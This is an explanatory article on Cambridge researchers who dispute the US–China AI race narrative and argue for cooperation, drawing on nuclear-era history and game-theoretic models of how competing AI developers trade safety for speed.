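# Cambridge critics of the US–China AI race and their case for cooperation

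## Who are the Cambridge critics, and what do they object to?

Since 2017 a small group of researchers around the University of Cambridge has argued against the idea that the United States and China are racing to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI). The central figure is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance and leads several joint projects with colleagues in China. He and his co-authors hold that talk of a race exaggerates what China is doing and makes a dangerous contest more likely. They also think the two countries could cooperate on AI despite deep differences.

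The critics object to what they call the race narrative, the story that the United States and China are competing to reach powerful AI first and that the winner gains lasting dominance. Many officials in Washington accept it. The US government included the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, and in 2026 President Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Two centres and a handful of authors

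Most of the group's Cambridge members have worked at one or both of two research centres. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the entire human species. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in October 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust and with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, as partners. It studies only AI, but covers more aspects of it than the older centre does. At the launch, the University of Cambridge (2016) listed autonomous weapons, the transparency of algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy among its first projects. Both centres have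 been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023.

Ó hÉigeartaigh earned a doctorate in genome evolution and managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology before he became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he helped the founders set the centre up from 2013 to 2015, led its major research projects until 2020 and was acting director from 2021 to 2023. He also helped develop the Leverhulme Centre and directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two centres. Outside Cambridge, he has co-chaired the international governance programme of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He therefore takes part in the kind of cooperation he recommends, which gives him first-hand knowledge of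 Chinese institutions and also a stake in the debate over it.

Stephen Cave was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre when he and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the earliest of the group's papers. After earning a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge, he served in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave*. His research is partly about how people portray intelligent machines, which may be why that paper focuses so much on rhetoric. Jess Whittlestone, whose doctorate is in behavioural science, was a senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre from 2018 to 2021 and deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility. She went on to run AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to CSaP's *Dr Jess Whittlestone*.

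The Cambridge critics come from the study of catastrophe and do not think AI is overrated. Some of the people they disagree with share that background and have much the same picture of what AI might become, but have drawn opposite conclusions about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh once set up a project at Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the same institute, was later among the officials behind the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by Yi-Ling Liu, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors.

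Others at Cambridge also make this argument. In June 2026 the university's Bennett School (2026) published an anthology against treating AI as a zero-sum competition, with essays by the economist Diane Coyle and the historian of war Lawrence Freedman, among others.

### The main works

Four works carry most of the argument.

- Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a five-page conference paper dated November 2017, assess the risks of the race narrative and of an actual race, and look for other ways to describe the development of AI.
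- ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, argue that misunderstanding does more to divide East and West on AI than people suppose, and that countries can agree on practical rules without agreeing on values.
- "The most dangerous fiction", which Ó hÉigeartaigh circulated in 2025 and published in 2026, contends that the strong version of the race narrative does not describe what China is doing.
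- "When the chips are down" (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and investors have used the race narrative to get policies they want.

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), from the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, is the only one of these papers with Chinese co-authors, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu. It lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University among its institutional backers. The paper grew partly out of a July 2019 workshop of scholars from Britain, China and Japan. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott called it a fairly remarkable paper that had drawn surprisingly little attention beyond academia.

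Specialists, at least, received the 2018 paper more warmly, and it shared the best-paper award at its conference. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of the world's leading AI firms, sponsored the prize (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Best Paper Award*, 2018). By 2026 the Cambridge critics were writing about lobbying by such firms.

The argument also shifted. In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that a race might start, and granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitions to lead. The word "fiction" came seven years later, when the emphasis had moved to denying that the most alarming version, a race for world dominance, had started. The two positions are compatible, since a country can want to lead an industry without seeking world dominance.

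### Where the race narrative came from

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Scholars dispute how to translate its goal for 2030, which was for China to become either a world leader in AI or the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also contains a good deal about working with other countries. In the passage that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote, the State Council promised to take part in the global governance of AI, study common problems such as how to supervise safety, and deepen cooperation on laws and international rules.

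American technology and defence circles took up the ambition to lead. Transformer cites an article in *The Atlantic*, sponsored by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, that compared the new contest to the space race and suggested it might matter more. Other analysts that year also described AI as a contest between the two countries. Criticism of this view soon followed, with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finishing their paper that November.

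The narrative of 2017 was mainly about industry and national standing. A stronger version, which spread through Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, depends on a few technical ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain how AGI might quickly become superintelligence. AI systems help with research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at research. If that loop ran fast enough, a country that started a few months ahead might soon be impossible to catch. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Anyone who believes that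 AGI is close, that the loop is fast and that the leader could turn its lead into power has reason to see second place as defeat.

Each of those beliefs is open to doubt. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have any effect. The timing of AGI is also uncertain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, respondents estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers say it has already arrived.

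In international relations, an arms race is a contest in which each rival builds up military power because the other does, though writers on AI use the phrase loosely for almost any competition in the field. A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen without an aggressor. If the United States began a crash programme to build AGI purely because it feared that China already had one, China would have a reason to start a programme even if it had none before. AI makes the problem worse than missiles did because outsiders cannot easily count AI systems or measure what they can do, so neither side can readily show the other that it is holding back.

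### Four contests under one word

People who say "the AI race" may mean any of several competitions, and these differ in whether anyone can win them.

The term "arms race" fits military AI best, because armed forces are competing to put AI into weapons, intelligence and command. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, still objects to the metaphor because a race implies a finish line, while military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. The Cambridge critics acknowledge this competition. In 2020 they warned that automated targeting and response might give each country an individual advantage but leave everyone less safe, because events in a crisis could move too fast for human judgement.

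Economic leadership means having the strongest AI industry, the best researchers and the largest revenues. The 2030 goal in China's plan is mostly about this kind of leadership. Countries can gain and lose ground in it for decades, and more than one can grow rich from it.

Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of AI into use across an economy, as distinct from building the most capable model. A country could lead in adoption with models somewhat behind the best. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest plan for the technology, aims to put AI to use in one industry after another. The Trump administration has also moved towards defining victory as adoption. David Sacks, as the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese technology.

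Another contest is the race to be first to AGI. It is the only one with something like a finish line and a winner who supposedly takes everything. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

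The right chip policy depends on which contest is meant. If the race is to AGI, it makes sense to keep advanced chips out of China, as the Biden administration tried to do. If the race is for adoption, American chips in Chinese data centres can count as a success, and Sacks has argued that selling them is better than giving China a reason to build its own. Both policies have been justified with the same slogan. Confusing the contests can also lead people to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, for example by treating a Chinese plan to lead an industry as proof that China is rushing to build superintelligence. The critics have to avoid the same mistake in reverse, since evidence that China is not rushing to AGI would reveal little about its military ambitions.

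### Claims that stand or fall separately

The Cambridge position consists of four separate claims, though readers often take it as a general plea for calm. Evidence that would settle one claim may have no bearing on the others.

One of the critics' claims is that talk of a race is harmful because it breeds mistrust and gives governments and companies an excuse to neglect safety. They say it can do this whether or not anyone is racing. Testing this claim would require studying how speeches, reports and headlines affect what people do.

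Another claim is that an actual race would be dangerous, because rivals in a hurry may cut corners on safety or end up in conflict. This could be true even if nobody is racing. Rendall and colleagues, who are not part of the Cambridge group, make a similar case. They name three dangers for the United States: it might lose the race, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of the AI it produces.

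The critics' most noticed claim is that the race as usually described is not happening. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that objects to the race narrative only "in its stronger forms", in which both countries are running for global dominance. The same passage accepts that companies, most of them American, are racing to AGI. A shorter piece by Ó hÉigeartaigh states the claim bluntly in its title, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. The claim describes Chinese policy at a particular time, so a change of policy in Beijing could make it false.

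The critics' last claim is that cooperation is possible. Most of the support comes from the 2020 paper, which makes the fairly modest argument that countries can agree on some practical matters while still disagreeing about others.

Many informed people accept only some of the critics' claims. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers. He accepts the danger but not the claim that the race is a "fiction", and he has little hope for cooperation in the near term. Rendall and colleagues are closer to the Cambridge position. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others. One could also agree that a race would be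 dangerous, doubt that China would keep any bargain, and conclude that a long American lead is the safest option available. This position is probably the hardest for the critics to answer, because it relies on their own account of the danger.

The claim that the race is a fiction and the claim that race talk does harm are logically separate, but events can connect them. If China is racing, some race talk is fair warning, and its harms have to be weighed against the harm of complacency. If China is not racing, the talk is mistaken, but Chinese officials can still hear it and act on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He would then be right about the harm, but the race would eventually become real.

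## Can talk of a race do harm even if nobody is racing?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, so they could object to it without first establishing what China was doing. When they finished their paper in November 2017, China's AI plan was four months old, and hardly anyone could have established this.

Their two main examples of harm were that developers and governments might cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict might rise. In his slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh added a further worry, "What if race is won?" The Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, put the slides online.

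### Dangers of the talk itself

For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. They looked for phrases such as "arms race", "Cold War" and "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Such phrases imply that the reader's country could fall behind a dangerous rival.

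Talk of a race can affect debate at home, because if second place means defeat, a safety review or a new law looks like a delay that helps the enemy. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and warns that people who think this way may come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them altogether. He thinks the race makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely, whether it is a mere narrative or a reality. In an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Such an argument can sway legislators whether or not China is seeking dominance.

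Talk of a race can also start one. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how this could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose officials in one country see little strategic value in AI, but hear that a rival's leaders think it will decide who dominates the world. The officials have to consider how the rival will act on that belief and what risks it will take, so they might start an AI programme as a precaution. The rival's leaders would then notice the programme and conclude that they had been right.

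Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. It drew much attention from the media and serious national security thinkers, yet it appears to have been off the cuff. It was neither a statement of Russian policy nor a summary of any military study.

According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of racing see the two countries as being in something like a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Which game the countries are playing depends partly on what their leaders think AGI will bring. If someone persuades both governments that the winner takes everything, they may start to race even though the technology has not changed. The paper rejects the prisoner's dilemma picture, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A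 government that treats its rival's choice as fixed therefore overlooks one of the harms of racing.

In slides for the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "Beliefs matter" in a passage on how an AGI race might emerge. He suggested that AGI might at some point seem imminent, and that people might then think there was no room for many winners. The same rhetoric could therefore do more harm later than it did in 2017.

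Others at Cambridge reached similar conclusions. Heather Roff, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), called the arms-race frame inaccurate and potentially dangerous. Countries are competing over research, adoption and deployment in every sector of their economies, which she did not consider an arms race. A government that sees every commercial advance as a weapon will find much more to fear. The Bennett School's 2026 anthology went further, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. It attributed the framing's power less to its accuracy than to its ability to fulfil itself and narrow political choices.

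Only evidence can show whether race talk has actually done such harm, and any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Alarm about a rival can persuade a legislature to pay for things worth having. Alarm over Sputnik, for example, helped persuade the United States Congress to create NASA and pass the National Defense Education Act in 1958.

### Dangers of an actual race, whoever wins it

Developers in a race have less time to be careful, because one who stops to test a system risks losing the lead to one who doesn't. Formal models of competing developers make this trade-off between speed and care precise.

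Rendall and colleagues list several ways a race could make superintelligence more dangerous. It would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It would draw money and people away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to do that research together. It would also encourage secrecy, so the public would know less about the risks others were taking on its behalf. Officials unwilling to fall behind might even tolerate a greater than one in ten chance of losing control of the technology.

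Some developers would be careless even if the superpowers were not racing. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A truce between Washington and Beijing would not make those people more careful, but it would remove one excuse for carelessness, probably the most powerful one, since a government can suspend rules that a company has to obey.

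Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also attended a workshop on how to avoid an AI race. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, wrote up the discussion, which included participants from the University of Tokyo and Peking University. One pitfall they describe is that developers and other important parties may ignore safety procedures, or agreements, to put the technology to use sooner. A race can therefore weaken agreements between rivals as well as a company's own testing.

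The danger of conflict comes mainly from the side that is behind. If its leaders think the front-runner is about to gain permanent dominance, they have a reason to attack while they still can. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar reasoning against those who want the United States to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers more likely. Supporters of racing can't easily answer this by disputing assumptions that their own case depends on.

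*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports something similar from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people play governments and AI firms. The organisers frequently saw strong, careful safety efforts fail late in the game because states that were behind started a conflict to prevent an adversary's lasting dominance. As they ran the games, the organisers became significantly more worried about a war over AI. A leading state can therefore develop AI safely and still provoke an attack, since a rival may fear a safe system controlled by its adversary as much as an unsafe one.

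The games are weak evidence of how real governments would behave. They show what players think officials would do, and players don't risk real losses, such as the destruction of a city. Many players have presumably also heard for years that AI is a race with one winner. If they act on that story in a game, that is some evidence that the story influences people, but little evidence of what presidents and generals would do.

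### Dangers of one side winning

Even if a race ended without a war or an accident, its winner might hold power that nobody else could check. The other pitfall the GoodAI workshop identified was that most people might not share in the technology's benefits. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy, which should trouble people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy.

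*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that people who played the Chinese government tended to prioritize AI that reliably did what its makers intended. As a result, in games that China "won", players had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. The winning system still gave China power, because it spread very Chinese values, and other players would sometimes go to war to stop that. Players generally portrayed AI firms as less responsible than either government. These are again the players' impressions, but they at least suggest that people familiar with the subject don't assume a Chinese lead would be reckless.

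This danger depends more than the others on the technical assumption that AI can give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. If leads in AI turn out to be small or brief, nobody wins in that sense. Corner-cutting and conflict require only that people in charge believe a decisive lead is possible, even if they are wrong.

### Whether to warn, and what to say instead

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the research community a role in responding to these risks. Researchers who warn in public about a race, however, also repeat the idea, and some listeners will remember only the race. If researchers keep quiet, people who favour racing can describe AI unopposed.

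Warning about a weapon can lead another country to develop it. A commenter on *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum essay by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, gave an example. Before the Second World War, Western writers discussed the dangers of germ warfare and called for a ban. Japanese officials supposedly took this to mean that Western countries had germ weapons, and began a programme that tested such weapons on a mass scale in China.

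Silence makes most sense when few people have heard of an idea. That was no longer true of the AI race in late 2017, and by 2019 Hagendorff thought a race had long since become established in practice. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh chose to speak, and put "AI Race" in the title of their paper. That choice seems right to me only in the sense that critics could no longer stop the idea from spreading but could still affect how people understood it. Ó hÉigeartaigh evidently did not consider the matter settled, since his 2019 slides listed "How do we talk about an AGI race?" among the open questions.

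The paper also explored other ways to frame the rush to develop powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides for the Future of Life Institute sketch what such a frame might contain. Ideally, he suggested, AGI would be safe, under control and developed through global cooperation, and people everywhere would be convinced that they would share in its benefits. He proposed studying models for a joint development project and for a worldwide agreement on benefits, and asked what would be "good enough" if the ideal could not be reached.

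A weakness of frames like this is that they describe what their supporters hope for, while companies really do compete for the same few researchers. An executive or an official may find that "race" describes their daily experience better than "cooperative venture".

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes an argument that relies less on goodwill. She grants that people in AI say they are racing and behave as if they were, but argues that going fast is not clearly good for them, even if they care only about themselves. In the Greek story, the Trojans gained nothing by getting the horse inside the walls quickly. This argument may be more persuasive to someone who distrusts China, because it appeals to self-interest. It can persuade only people who already think the technology could harm whoever builds it.

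### The atomic bomb project

Belfield's essay describes two cases in which capable, well-meaning people wrongly thought they were in a race. The first was the Manhattan Project. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Leo Szilard and other physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the project took 0.4% of US economic output.

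Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons. German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

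The Allied scientists did not know this. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British associate that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. According to Daniel Ellsberg, whose book *The Doomsday Machine* is one of Belfield's main sources, no other scientist resigned for that reason, and officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he gave his reasons. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

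Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, since a government at peace would have struggled to justify the cost. He also wonders whether international control would have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. Nobody can check either suggestion, and the second is especially speculative.

The Manhattan Project is an imperfect test of the claim about rhetoric, because it was secret and its scientists acted on private fears during a real war, not on public slogans. It supports a slightly different claim, that a false belief in a race can drive people to build a dangerous technology. It also suggests that correcting the belief may come too late. By 1944 the project had its own staff, budget and momentum, and only one scientist left because its original purpose had disappeared. This is a reason to challenge talk of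 a race early, before a large programme depends on it.

### The missile gap

Public talk played a larger part in the other case. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written for the US government by a panel of experts, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He and his colleagues believed that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

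The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960–61, with thousands to follow. Ellsberg recounts that a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, all at one site, so the earlier forecast was at least fifty times too high. The United States had about forty, ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

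Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had helped create the illusion by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". American institutions then sustained it. The Army and Navy had doubted the high estimates, but others sidelined their objections, and officials classified the corrected figure above top secret. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the missile gap, and historians still aren't sure how much he believed in it. Belfield judges that the scare brought forward the building and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years, and he notes that the American build-up did not slow once the truth was known.

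Even correcting the belief in a missile gap may have done harm. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, gave a speech signalling that Washington knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had made a conciliatory move over Berlin four days earlier, and Belfield reports that the Soviet side took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union tested the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. Belfield thinks the episode may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Anyone correcting a race narrative therefore also has to consider how the rival will hear the correction.

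The same years also produced some of the founding works of arms control, so fear of a race does not always stop people from thinking about how to end one. People from the seminar behind those works later contributed to the superpowers' first nuclear arms agreement, in 1972.

### Was the fear reasonable?

One reader objected that Belfield's essay suffers from hindsight bias. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a murderous regime with a nuclear monopoly might have dominated Europe or a wider area. A government may be right to act on a modest chance of an outcome that bad. The Soviet Union also seemed about to take the lead in rockets after Sputnik.

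Belfield largely agrees. He considers the American decisions of 1939–42 and of about 1957–59 defensible on what people then knew. But he thinks better information would have been valuable in those years, and he objects that the build-ups continued once it arrived. This makes his argument considerably narrower, since it faults the scientists less for starting than for failing to check and stop.

The objection also fits AI less well than it first appears to. Whether a sprint is worthwhile depends on how likely the rival is to be sprinting, how bad losing would be, and how much harm the sprint itself could do. A tiny chance of a terrible defeat can justify a large effort if the effort is fairly safe. But the Cambridge critics think rushing to AGI could itself be catastrophic and could prompt a rival to rush as well. Anyone who shares those fears needs stronger evidence of a race than Roosevelt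 did before joining one.

Another reader questioned Belfield's choice of cases. Both of his main examples involve an overestimated enemy, and he mentions contrary ones only briefly. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it succeeded in 1949, four years after the war, with the help of espionage. Intelligence about rivals' battleships in the early 1900s may have been accurate. The nuclear rivalry after 1949 was real, even if mistakes fed it.

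Other examples support Belfield's argument. In the mid-1950s, American estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and made only 93 in total. The Soviet government made a similar error in the 1970s. It assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and cheated on a huge scale itself, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme. This case suggests that a treaty alone may not cure mistrust.

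Belfield conceded that his essay, which he meant as a cautionary tale, could not settle whether governments overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them. He sees some reasons to expect overestimates, such as the interest that armed services and their suppliers have in larger budgets, but he called the question open.

His practical advice still holds despite the objection, because it does not assume that the race is imaginary. He says people should be highly confident that a rival has a crash programme before backing one themselves. They could look for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, track who uses large amounts of computing power and where, and follow government spending. He also tells scientists not to give up their influence too easily. A sprint to AGI would need AI researchers, just as the bomb needed physicists, and those researchers can refuse to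 join or can leave if the reason for the sprint disappears.

### Scharre and the danger of unsafe systems

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, reached a similar conclusion. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the idea of an AI arms race is wrong about the risks of AI and creates new ones. He wrote that the perception of a race endangers each country more than falling behind does, because it will lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use.

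Scharre agrees with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that the perception of a race can itself do harm. Unlike many who worry about AGI, he dismisses fears of a robot uprising as science fiction and expects the threat to come from humans. This makes his argument easier to accept, because it applies to a faulty targeting system as much as to a superintelligent one and doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive or whether anyone could win a race to it.

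It also gives governments a selfish reason to be careful. An unreliable weapon endangers the country that fields it, so that country has reason to test it properly whatever its rival does. But the benefit of speed may come at once, while an accident may come later or never. A commander who believes the other side already has a faster system may take that risk, and the unsafe system will then be in the field even if the belief is false.

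## Does competition lead developers to skimp on safety?

The problem of cut corners had been modelled mathematically before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI and calculated how much care each would take. They thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussing the work.

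### How the model works

Suppose n teams are competing. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

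A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. That point rarely changes who wins if abilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, a weak team can beat a strong one by being slightly more reckless.

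Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to AI developers' real position, since developers know their staff and money but not how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same situation, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

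Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. This is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than ε, and with evenly spread abilities it is the same for any number of rivals.
- Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the extra chance of winning is worth ε × se/μ.
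- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at se/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives μ/(ne). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the equilibrium level is the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne). This matches the paper's result.

When μ = 1, two teams with full enmity (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster drops to zero. Five teams with full enmity each choose a safety level of 1/5, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

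If two bitter rivals both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would win almost 60% of the time and expect about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5, where a team that moved alone to 0.4 or 0.6 would do slightly worse. With both at 0.5, each would expect a payoff of 0.25, half what it would expect if both chose complete safety.

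### When the teams know more

One might expect better information to make the teams more careful, but in this model it often does the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own ability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
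|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. It seldom wins, so extra risk rarely harms it, while extra speed might bring it victory. When every team's ability is public, the danger comes from close contests instead. The leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, because a rival just behind would overtake it by taking more risks.

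Ignorance is always at least as safe as either kind of knowledge. Whether it is safer for teams to know about each other as well as themselves, rather than only themselves, depends on the model's parameters. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. But if μ is 2 and the two teams are bitter rivals, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

The paper's practical advice is close to what the Cambridge critics later recommended. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge into joint projects. They would also steer research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. Secrecy might help in some cases, but they note that it can also hinder trust.

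The model assumes that safety slows development, so it cannot show that real developers face this trade-off. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their systems effective. A company whose AI ignores instructions will struggle to sell it, so competition might encourage developers to make AI that follows them. Competition gives developers less reason to take precautions against rare catastrophes, because customers may never notice those precautions.

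### Adding luck and time

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and a weaker team may have the right idea first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how reliably better performance brings victory. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 73% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

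More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then gives a developer a much better chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built. The United States spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

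Luck also changes the finding about information. If two states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one may give up and the stronger one can take its time, but if they learn that they are close, both may skimp on safety. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of abilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. This complicates Belfield's advice to find out whether a rival is really racing. Learning that China was far behind, or not trying, would calm an American government, but learning that it was level might alarm it if officials also thought that a small lead would be enough to win.

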